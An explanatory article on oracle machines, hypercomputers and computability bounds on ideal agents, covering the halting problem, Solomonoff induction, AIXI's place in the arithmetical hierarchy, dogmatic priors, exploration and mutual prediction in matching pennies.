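# Oracles and hypercomputation as bounds on what reasoning agents can achieve

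## What oracles and hypercomputers are, and how they bound an agent

Oracles and hypercomputers are imagined computing devices that theorists use to work out what a reasoning agent could achieve if computing power were no obstacle. For example, a theorist might ask whether two players with unlimited computers could predict each other. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Neither player ever moves, and a faster computer only runs more levels of the same regress. A theorist can avoid this regress by supposing an *oracle*, a device that answers a fixed class of questions in one step, whether or not any computer could answer them. The theorist can then try to prove either that every agent with the oracle still fails, which would mean that slow hardware was not the difficulty, or that some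 agent with the oracle succeeds.

In the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, often worked out what a program would do with unlimited computing power, an approach it called *unbounded analysis*. Nobody in this literature proposes to build oracles or hypercomputers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses the question of the two players at length, and treats computability theory "only as a conceptual tool" for a problem in game theory. A later section covers the dispute over how much we can learn from such results about agents with finite computers.

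### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. The table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Alan Turing devised the model in 1936 to make the informal idea of computability exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that a task seems computable if a machine can complete it by carrying out some list of instructions, but what counts as such a list may depend on the machine. The Church-Turing thesis removes this dependence. It says, in the common formulation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective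 computation, meaning everything a person could work out by following fixed rules. "Program" can therefore stand for "Turing machine" from here on, whatever the programming language.

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which is which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is equivalent to the claim that this program never stops. The *halting problem* is to find a single program that correctly determines whether any given program stops on any given input. Such a program would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other open problems.

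No program can correctly determine, for every program p and input x, whether p eventually stops on x. Suppose a program H could do this, always outputting "stops" or "runs forever" after finitely many steps. We could then use H to build a program D that takes the code of any program p and runs H to check whether p stops when given its own code as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

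This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a supposed predictor predicts about it. The name comes from a grid with all programs listed down the side and their codes along the top, where each cell records whether that program stops on that code. D differs from every program in the list in the diagonal cell, which pairs that program with its own code, so D cannot be in the list.

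The theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every program, whether it stops. For any one program, a program that just prints the correct verdict exists, even if nobody knows which of the two possible verdicts is correct. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that a program runs forever.

In the theory of agents, H can be read as a predictor and D as the agent it tries to predict. D has access to the prediction and acts against it. Wyeth and colleagues note that, for this reason, algorithms cannot normally predict their own behaviour. The two players in the opening question are in a similar position, since each one's choice depends on a prediction of the other's.

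### Oracle machines and the ladder above them

In his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (published in 1939), Turing (1938) studied what happens when a mathematician keeps strengthening a logical system to capture truths that it cannot prove. In one short section, he imagines "a kind of oracle as it were", specifying only that "it cannot be a machine". An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine with one extra operation. When it enters a special internal state, the oracle decides the question that the machine has marked on its tape, and the machine moves into one of two other states depending on the answer.

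Turing then applied his 1936 proof to oracle machines almost unchanged. An oracle machine is satisfactory if it prints 0s and 1s forever. If some oracle machine could pick out the satisfactory ones, another could list them and print, as its nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. This new machine would also be satisfactory, so it would be the kth machine on the list for some k. Its kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no oracle machine can pick out the satisfactory ones.

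The halting proof also applies to machines with an oracle. Let O be a *halting oracle*, which determines whether any given ordinary program ever stops. Suppose a program H could use O to determine whether any given program that uses O ever stops. We can build D from H as before. D runs H, which uses O, so D is one of the programs that H covers, and running D on its own code produces the same contradiction. The argument works for any oracle, so machines with a given oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines with that oracle.

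The proof does not rule out O itself, because O answers questions only about ordinary programs, and D is not an ordinary program, since it consults O. This restriction keeps the halting oracle free of contradiction, but it also makes the oracle less useful for studying players who reason about each other, because two players with the same halting oracle both fall outside the class it covers.

Halting oracles form a hierarchy of increasing strength. In Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, a level-1 halting oracle decides whether ordinary programs stop, and a level-2 halting oracle decides whether programs with a level-1 oracle stop. For any oracle A, logicians write A′, the *jump* of A, for the halting oracle that decides whether programs with access to A stop, and no machine with A can compute A′.

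The rungs match the levels of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies statements by logical form. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the hierarchy by counting alternations between "there is" and "for every" in front of a condition that an ordinary program can check.

| Level | Form of the question | Example | Device that settles every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a checkable condition | "Program p stops within 1,000 steps" | an ordinary program |
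| First | there is a y such that ... | "Program p stops on input 7" | a level-1 halting oracle |
| Second | for every x there is a y such that ... | "Program p stops on every input" | a level-2 halting oracle |

In the first-level example, y is the step at which the program stops. In the second-level example, x is the input and y is the step at which the program stops on that input. Each level also contains the negations of its own statements, so "program p never stops on input 7" belongs to the first level. Logicians call first-level statements that begin with "there is" Σ₁ and those that begin with "for every" Π₁, and they number the higher levels the same way.

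A level-1 oracle partly answers the second-level example. An agent could ask the oracle whether p stops on input 0, then on input 1, and so on. If p fails to stop on some input, the agent finds out after finitely many questions, but otherwise it keeps asking forever. More generally, by Post's theorem, the questions of one level are those whose "yes" (or whose "no") a machine can confirm with an oracle for the level below.

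Turing's own oracle answered second-level questions. His standard form was "this function is zero for infinitely many numbers", which he showed to be interchangeable with "for every x there is a y". He used the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, as an example of a problem that such an oracle would settle. (Later mathematicians found an equivalent statement at the first level, so a plain halting oracle would do.)

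The ladder partly answers the question about the two players. A player with a level-2 oracle can predict any player with a level-1 oracle by asking what that player's program does. The weaker player cannot generally predict the stronger one, whose program may depend on answers the weaker player cannot get. Arbital describes an agent Y with a strong oracle and a weak proof system, and an agent X with a weaker oracle and a stronger proof system. Y can predict X directly, while X can only prove things about Y. The oracles encode what each agent knows about the other in a form that makes proofs easy. But on the ladder, players can predict only those with weaker oracles, so it does not cover equal players who each predict the other.

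### Answers that arrive only in the limit

Some uncomputable quantities are closer to computable than others. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish between them using an approximating program φ(x, k), which takes an input x and a stage number k and always finishes. A larger k means more computing time.

A function f is *computable* if a program outputs f(x) for any input x. If f(x) is a real number, such as a probability, the program has to come within any margin of error that the user names in advance. (Wyeth and colleagues call this case "estimable", because they find "computable" ambiguous for real numbers.) A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can compute approximations φ(x, k) that never fall as k grows and that approach f(x) from below. Each approximation is then a guaranteed minimum, but the user never learns how far it is from the true value. A function is *limit-computable*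 if the approximations approach f(x) as k grows but may move up or down along the way, so the user can't tell when they are right. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", because the user can stop it at any time and take a provisional answer.

The halting problem gives two simple examples. Let f(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 otherwise, and let φ(p, k) be 1 if p halts within k steps and 0 otherwise. As k increases, the guess φ(p, k) starts at 0 and moves up at most once, so f is lower semicomputable, although the diagonal argument shows that it is not computable. Now let g(p, q) be 1 if p halts and q does not, and 0 otherwise. The natural guess starts at 0, changes to 1 if p halts first, and returns to 0 if q halts later. So g is limit-computable, but its guess may have to move both up and down.

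A function is limit-computable exactly when a machine with a halting oracle (a level-1 oracle) can compute it. This is Shoenfield's limit lemma, and it explains why the level-1 oracle comes up so often in work on agents.

If the guesses φ(x, 0), φ(x, 1), φ(x, 2) and so on eventually settle on the right answer, a machine with a halting oracle can find that answer. For each stage k in turn, the machine writes a program that searches the later stages for a guess different from φ(x, k), and asks the oracle whether that program halts. When the oracle first answers "no", φ(x, k) is the right answer, because no later guess differs from it. The oracle must eventually answer "no" because the guesses settle.

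If a machine with a halting oracle computes f(x), an ordinary computer can compute f(x) in the limit by imitating that machine in stages. At stage k, the computer runs the machine for k steps. Whenever the machine consults the oracle about some program, the computer substitutes the answer "stops" if that program has stopped within k steps and "runs forever" if it has not. The true computation consults the oracle only finitely often, and each queried program that stops does so after finitely many steps. Once k exceeds all of these stopping times and the length of the true computation, every substitute answer is correct, and so is the output. However, nobody can tell in general when that stage has come.

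So an ordinary computer can approximate any agent that is computable with a halting oracle, but with no guarantee of how good the approximation is at a given moment. Leike and Hutter point out that this is the highest level at which an ordinary computer can do so. Approximating an agent above that level requires a halting oracle.

### Hypercomputers and very large finite computers

A *hypercomputer* is an imagined machine that answers questions no finite computer, however large, could answer. The standard example is an ordinary computer with a halting oracle attached. Arbital's definition refers to questions that have no answer "in the limit of arbitrarily large finite computers". This phrase needs care because, by the limit lemma, ever larger computers do converge on the right answer to each halting question. But no finite computer provides a general method for recognising that the answer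 is final.

Many problems that look just as hopeless in practice don't need a hypercomputer. Leike and Hutter observe that exhaustive search of the game tree would solve chess, Go and backgammon. The tree for chess is enormous but finite. In *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that clever engineering might get about 10^100 computations out of our universe. To get 10^(10^100), an engineer would have to get around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. A computation of 9^(9^(9^9)) steps would not fit inside a Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe we can observe.

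Yudkowsky argues that a computer of that size is, for practical purposes, as good as a hypercomputer, because neither will exist and both let a theorist ignore speed. He still counts it as progress when a theorist replaces a hypercomputer with a vast finite machine, since infinite cases have additional mathematical pitfalls. The halting problem shows how the two machines differ. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps without stopping, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A sufficiently larger computer can therefore decide whether it stops. But no finite computer can decide this for every program whose memory may grow without limit.

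The diagonal argument also applies to finite machines. Suppose a predictor always replies within T steps. A program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted needs only slightly more than T steps, and the predictor gets it wrong. Larger machines can predict smaller ones, much as higher oracles can predict lower ones, but two machines of the same size have the same difficulty predicting each other as two players with the same oracle.

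### Three theorems about proof and truth

Agents in this literature often reason by proof as well as by computation. They work in a *formal theory*, which consists of axioms and rules that a program can check. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols that can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. Three classical theorems limit what an agent can achieve by reasoning this way.

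By **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem**, no consistent formal theory that includes PA can prove its own consistency. A reasoner who accepts only what PA proves therefore can never establish that PA is free of contradiction, unless PA is contradictory, in which case it proves everything.

**Tarski's theorem on truth** shows that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Every set in the arithmetical hierarchy can be defined in arithmetic, so an oracle for all arithmetical truth would have to be above every level of the hierarchy.

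**Löb's theorem.** Let T be a formal theory that includes PA, and let S be any sentence. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. A reasoner who works in T therefore cannot show that a proof of S in T would be reliable unless the reasoner can also prove S itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which S is 0 = 1. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

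A *provability oracle* determines whether a statement has a proof in a given theory. This is a first-level question because it concerns whether a proof exists, and a program can check any candidate. A halting oracle can answer it by determining whether a program that searches through all proofs for one of the statement ever stops. A provability oracle for PA is exactly as strong as a halting oracle, provided that PA proves no false claims of the form "this program stops". If a program does stop, PA can prove it by writing out the run step by step, so an agent can learn whether a program stops by asking the oracle whether PA proves that it does.

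An agent with a halting oracle can find out whether PA is consistent by asking whether a search through PA's theorems for 0 = 1 ever halts. If PA is consistent, the oracle answers "no", and the agent has learned something that PA cannot prove. Theorists therefore have to specify an agent's oracle and its proof system separately, as in Arbital's example of X and Y.

### The two kinds of bound

An *impossibility result* proves that no agent of a stated kind reaches a goal, even with a given oracle, which puts an upper bound on what such agents can achieve. The bound also applies to agents with ordinary computers, because they are equivalent to agents that never use the oracle. No improvement in their hardware or algorithms would let them reach the goal. This inference holds only if the task stays the same. In many results on games, the opponent also has the oracle, which makes the opponent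 harder to predict. Failure against such an opponent does not by itself imply failure against an ordinary one.

A *possibility result* is a proof that some agent with the stated oracle reaches the goal, which puts a lower bound on what is achievable with that oracle. The proof doesn't provide a runnable program, but it shows that the goal is not contradictory. This matters for goals such as mutual prediction, where contradiction is the main worry.

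Both kinds appear together in a recent preprint, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026). Lu considers a learner that picks up a rule by questioning a teacher, and asks when the learner can do without the teacher and still be certain of every future answer. In the simplest case, the learner has two programs, h and k, both of which always finish with the answer 0 or 1, and the teacher follows one of them. The learner needs a finite set of test questions such that, if h and k agree on the tests, they agree on everything. Once it has this set, the learner only has to find a test on which the programs differ, ask the teacher that question and keep the program that matches the teacher's answer. If the programs agree on every test, either one will do.

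Lu proves that no program can produce such a test set for every pair h and k, because doing so would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Given any program p, let h always answer 0, and let k(n) be 1 if p stops at exactly step n and 0 otherwise. The two programs agree everywhere if and only if p never stops, so running both on a test set for them would show whether p stops. A halting oracle makes the task possible because it determines whether a search for a disagreement between h and k ever stops. If the search stops, the disagreement it finds serves as the single test. If it doesn't, the programs agree everywhere and need no test. Lu states both results for an arbitrary oracle A. Machines with A cannot produce the test sets, but machines with A′ can.

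Lu is careful to limit the negative half to a single procedure that must work for all pairs, and every impossibility result of this type calls for the same care. If h and k are guaranteed to differ, an ordinary search finds a disagreement without an oracle. Real learners may well have such a guarantee, or a proof about their own particular programs.

Results like Lu's also show how strong an oracle a goal requires. Leike and Hutter use "upper bound" for a proof that a certain level of the hierarchy is enough, and "lower bound" for a proof that anything weaker is not. These bounds on the oracle run opposite to bounds on achievement, because proving that a modest oracle is enough shows that an agent can do a lot with it. Leike and Hutter apply the idea to AIXI, Hutter's definition of an ideal agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment. Under one definition of long-run reward, even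 choosing actions that are close to the best takes more than a halting oracle, but under a slightly different definition a halting oracle is enough.

They regard that difference as decisive because they hold that an ideal agent that is not limit-computable would be useless as a guide to practical research. They propose this as a standard and do not prove it. It is also lenient, since a limit-computable ideal may still take longer to approximate than anyone could wait, but it does give a reason to care about an oracle's level. The two players of the opening question need an oracle that answers questions about machines using that same oracle. *Reflective oracles* can do this without contradicting the diagonal argument because they may answer at random in borderline cases. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some of them are limit-computable, so the players need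 nothing stronger than the first rung of the ladder.

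## Ideal prediction and how uncomputable it is

Prediction is easier to study when the data does not respond to the forecast than when it comes from an opponent who may be predicting back. In the standard setting, a predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each new bit, gives a probability that it will be 1. An ideal predictor would eventually predict well on every sequence that a program can generate. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor does this.

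### Putnam's sequence

Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and set it two conditions. The machine must eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning that the probabilities it gives to the pattern's bits approach 1. It must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it as a method.

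No machine meets both conditions. Given any computable predictor, we can run it to get its forecast, write down the bit that is less probable under that forecast, feed that bit back as data and repeat. When the forecast is exactly 1/2, we write a 1. For example, the predictor could be Laplace's rule of succession, which, after n bits, k of them 1s, gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1.

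| Bits so far | Forecast for 1 | Bit we write | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The rule gives these four bits together a probability of 1/30, which is worse than the 1/16 from blind guessing. The sequence goes on alternating forever, and Laplace's rule never notices because it only counts. A cleverer predictor would spot the alternation, but the same construction then produces a different sequence on which that predictor fails. The sequence is always computable, because the predictor is, so some program prints all of it without a single error. (If a program can only approximate the forecasts, it can compute each one to within 0.05 and write a bit whose probability is at most 0.55.)

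Carnap rejected the first condition. He wanted to consider only laws under which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, and a computable predictor can learn all of those. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam replied that existing scientific methods could establish it, so an adequate formula should be able to as well.

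Putnam also thought that his proof does not apply to scientists, because they keep the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data. Sterkenburg answers that this method learns only patterns that somebody proposes. If a program proposes the hypotheses, the method is a computable predictor, so the proof applies to it.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that keeps Putnam's first condition and gives up the second. Take a universal machine, which can run any program, and feed it an endless series of coin flips as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. Any particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^−|p|, so

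M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where p includes only the bits that the machine has read by the time it has printed x. The forecast for a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Short programs count for more, and a program drops out of the forecast as soon as it prints a wrong bit.

No program can list exactly the programs that print forever, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. Solomonoff's mixture therefore also includes programs that print a few bits and then stop printing. As a result, M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), and mathematicians call M a *semimeasure*. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970.

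The most important property of M is *dominance*, which means that M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the random source of the data gives it. Suppose the source gives each string x the probability μ(x), and some L-bit program imitates the source by turning further coin flips into data. The first L flips spell out this program with probability 2^−L, so M(x) ≥ 2^−L μ(x) for every string x.

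Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses dominance to limit how much worse a mixture can do than any predictor it contains. Let the loss on each bit be −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The losses add up to −log₂ M(x) for M and −log₂ μ(x) for the true source, so by dominance M loses at most L bits more than the source on every individual sequence, however long.

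If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, M's total loss is at most 100 bits. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. Putnam's construction makes a computable predictor give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, or only slightly more, at every step.

For random sources, the loss bound also limits the error in the forecasts. Write m_t for M's forecast of a 1 at step t and u_t for the forecast of someone who knows the source. Pinsker's inequality says that the expected extra loss at each step, in natural logarithms, is at least 2(m_t − u_t)². Adding up over all steps gives

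expected total of (m_t − u_t)² ≤ (L ln 2)/2.

For a 100-bit program, the right-hand side is about 34.7. The total squared error is finite even over an infinite sequence, so M's forecasts converge on the true ones. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so M could make about 3,466 of them on average. Some could come very late, because the bound does not restrict when errors occur.

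Changing the universal machine changes the length of every program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines. The bound therefore changes by a constant, but a strange enough machine can make that constant as large as we like. Solomonoff's followers often say that M vindicates Occam's razor because it favours short programs. Sterkenburg doubts this, because the proof that M is reliable uses only dominance, and the same class of predictors can be defined in other ways that give program length no special role.

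### Why the forecasts are only limit-computable

M is lower semicomputable. A program can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−|p| whenever a program p has printed x, so its estimate of M(x) only rises. The forecast M(x1)/M(x) is harder to approximate because its numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimate can go up or down. For example, suppose the running totals are 0.03 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), which makes the forecast 0.75. If the search then finds programs with a combined weight of 0.02 that print x followed by 0, the forecast falls to 0.03/0.06, or 0.5. The estimates still converge, so the forecast is limit-computable.

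Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no method can approach M's forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If such a method existed, a program could print 1s until the method confirmed that M's forecast for another 1 was above 1/2. The method would eventually confirm this, because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern that M learns. The program would then print a 0 and start again. This would generate a computable sequence on which M goes wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the loss bound.

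Leike and Hutter show that discarding the programs that stop printing makes the problem worse. For each number n, they build a program that prints a short label and then prints more only as it confirms further cases of a second-level statement about n. It prints forever exactly when the statement is true. A mixture that counts only programs that print forever therefore encodes the answers to second-level questions, and for a suitably built universal machine it is not even limit-computable.

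A predictor with a halting oracle can compute M's forecasts to any desired precision, but so can other programs with the same oracle. One such program prints whichever bit M assigns the lower probability, so M never learns its sequence. A larger mixture that covers all programs with a halting oracle does learn that sequence, but computing its forecasts requires a level-2 oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* describes the same pattern for any deterministic oracle A. The forecasts of the best predictor for sources defined with A can be computed with A′ but not with A. A later section covers reflective oracles, which allow the best predictor to use the same oracle as the sources.

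Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. He also rejects the defence that M is within reach because a program can approximate it. Someone who uses M has to decide when to stop approximating and issue a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on Putnam's sequence. If no program can make it, M remains out of reach even though a program can approximate it.

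This is a strong objection to using M as a prediction method, but M is still an upper bound on what computable predictors can achieve, because one with an L-bit program can't beat M by more than L bits of total loss.

### AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. On each turn t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives probabilities for percepts, based on the actions so far. AIXI starts from a prior that gives every lower semicomputable environment a positive weight w(ν), with more weight on environments that have shorter programs. The mixture ξ is the weighted sum of all these environments. For an agent that lives for m turns, AIXI's next action is

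argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where the symbol in brackets after each operator is what it ranges over. In words: consider every way the rest of the agent's life could go, and multiply the total reward in each by its probability under the mixture. Then work backwards from the last turn, adding up over the percepts that the environment might return and choosing the best action wherever the agent has a choice. Take the action that comes out best for the present turn. An agent with no fixed lifetime discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite.

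*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment. AIXI's formula also places the agent outside the world it models, which is a problem for agents that are part of the world they model.

### Where AIXI sits in the hierarchy

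No program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine supplies the prior. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that serves the same purpose as Putnam's sequence. If a program computed AIXI's actions, another program could run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes those actions, and reward 1 forever after it first deviates. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. When AIXI acts in it, AIXI learns to predict the rewards it receives, so its estimate of its future reward falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But every percept has matched the environment, so the environment has lost no weight and deviating is worth at least w. Since AIXI is optimal, it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

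AIXI is uncomputable, but if its lifetime is fixed, a halting oracle can compute the expected reward of each action to any accuracy. Like M's forecasts, this expected reward is a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below. Choosing the best action can require a stronger oracle. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent has to rule out every difference between them, however small, and this raises the upper bound on the oracle's strength by one level. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem, because it can compute each value accurately enough and take the action with the highest estimate.

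An infinite future adds another difficulty, because the mixture includes environments that end. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Hutter's original definition for infinite futures counts only rewards in histories that never end, so the agent presses the button for 0.01. To evaluate an action, this agent must determine whether the environment continues for every number of turns, which is a second-level question.

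Leike and Hutter use another definition that counts every reward the agent receives. Under that definition, the agent takes the 1. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only add to the total. A program can therefore approximate the total from below, which makes the expected reward limit-computable again. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets the theorist assign a utility directly to histories that end. An optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference.

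To prove lower bounds, Leike and Hutter build environments where the agent's actions answer hard questions. In one, the observations encode a program, and the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 on every later turn. The second gives 1 on every later turn if the program stops, and otherwise the environment ends. They use a universal mixture that gives this environment a weight of 1/2. Under this mixture, the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so any agent whose value is within 1/9 of the best possible must choose the second action exactly when the program stops. Anyone who could compute such an agent's actions could solve the halting problem. Replacing the halting question with a second-level one gives a higher bound for the original definition.

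| AIXI with an infinite future | Oracle that is enough | Oracle proved necessary for some universal machines |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, best action | level 3 | level 2 |
| Original definition, within ε of the best | level 2 | level 2 |
| Every reward counts, best action | level 2 | level 1 |
| Every reward counts, within ε of the best | level 1 | level 1 |

The upper and lower bounds match for near-optimal agents and leave a gap of one level for exactly optimal ones. So AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not limit-computable, at least for some universal machines, while an approximately optimal version that counts every reward is limit-computable for every universal machine. The margin ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little by choosing near-optimal actions.

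Limit-computability puts no bound on how long an approximation takes to converge. Hutter therefore defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only policies with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per turn. It searches for proofs that a policy never overestimates its own expected reward, and of the policies with such a proof, it follows the one with the highest estimate. The work per turn grows roughly as t × 2^l. With l = 100 there are about 10^30 candidate programs, so AIXItl is computable in principle but impractical to run, like solving chess by exhaustive search.

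### What a bad prior does to an agent with unlimited computing power

An oracle lets AIXI work out exactly what its prior implies, but it doesn't correct the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad prior can therefore make AIXI act badly forever. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to it.

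The construction adds one environment, called hell, which behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates from it. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so the agent's observations don't change their relative weights.

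If ε is 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent assigns hell a probability of about 0.91. If the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.09. As long as the policy's value under the ordinary mixture stays above 0.1, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that hell is not real.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3 per turn forever, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin averages 1/2. AIXI correctly learns the value of its own policy but never learns what the alternatives would have earned. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem in this prediction task, because distant punishments do not affect its choices.

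A pure predictor can't fail this way, because it receives the next bit whatever it forecast. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine need only ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is 4 bits when ε is 0.1. That change of machine would raise a predictor's error bound by four, but it can make an agent that learns only about the actions it takes permanently lose most of its reward.

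Another construction is for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m turns. The universal machine reads m random bits before it runs a program, and swaps the agent's actions on the turns where the bit is 1. The agent then expects the same results whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to tell which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the stationary distribution he needed does not exist.

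These results weaken the claims that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum when we average its rewards using another prior's weights. AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that beats it in some environment, there is a computable environment that gives the first policy reward 1 forever and the rival 0 once the two choose differently.

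Restricting the agent to finite resources doesn't solve the problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that exploits AIXItl's reliance on a fixed proof system to stop it from acting.

### Exploration as a remedy

The dogmatic agent goes wrong because it never tests its pessimistic beliefs, so the obvious fix is to make it explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) adds periods of exploration to AIXI. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in the class, regardless of the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable version, so a halting oracle is enough to achieve this guarantee.

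Leike proves a similar guarantee for *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture. Eventually such a draw leads the agent to depart from the policy, and the first reward above 0 after the departure rules out hell.

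*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as the reason AIXI need not converge on optimal behaviour, and recommends exploration such as Thompson sampling. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward without a model of the environment. The theorist still has to choose a prior for AIQI, in this case over predictors of reward.

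An oracle does not make exploration safe. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If one of these actions leads to hell, where every reward is 0, the agent is stuck there forever. Its later behaviour still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn more in hell. To prove that Thompson sampling also keeps the total loss from exploration small relative to the time elapsed, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

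## Why perfectly rational players could not predict each other

No program computes AIXI, so AIXI's prior excludes any opponent that plays like AIXI. There is therefore no guarantee that one AIXI will learn to predict another. Game theorists ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s and 1990s, when they asked how rational players could come to predict each other.

### Matching pennies between machines

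In *matching pennies*, players A and B each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the choices match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. Each cell of the table gives A's gain first and then B's.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited time and that each has the other's source code. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such a pair of programs can exist. Now suppose that each program predicts the other's choice correctly and plays the winning reply. If the choices match, B has lost, even though B knew A's choice and could have won by choosing the other side of the coin. If they differ, A has lost in the same way. So at least one player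 must have predicted wrongly or failed to act on a correct prediction.

This argument doesn't depend on how the players make their predictions, so they couldn't both succeed even if they had a cleverer way of analysing each other's code than running it.

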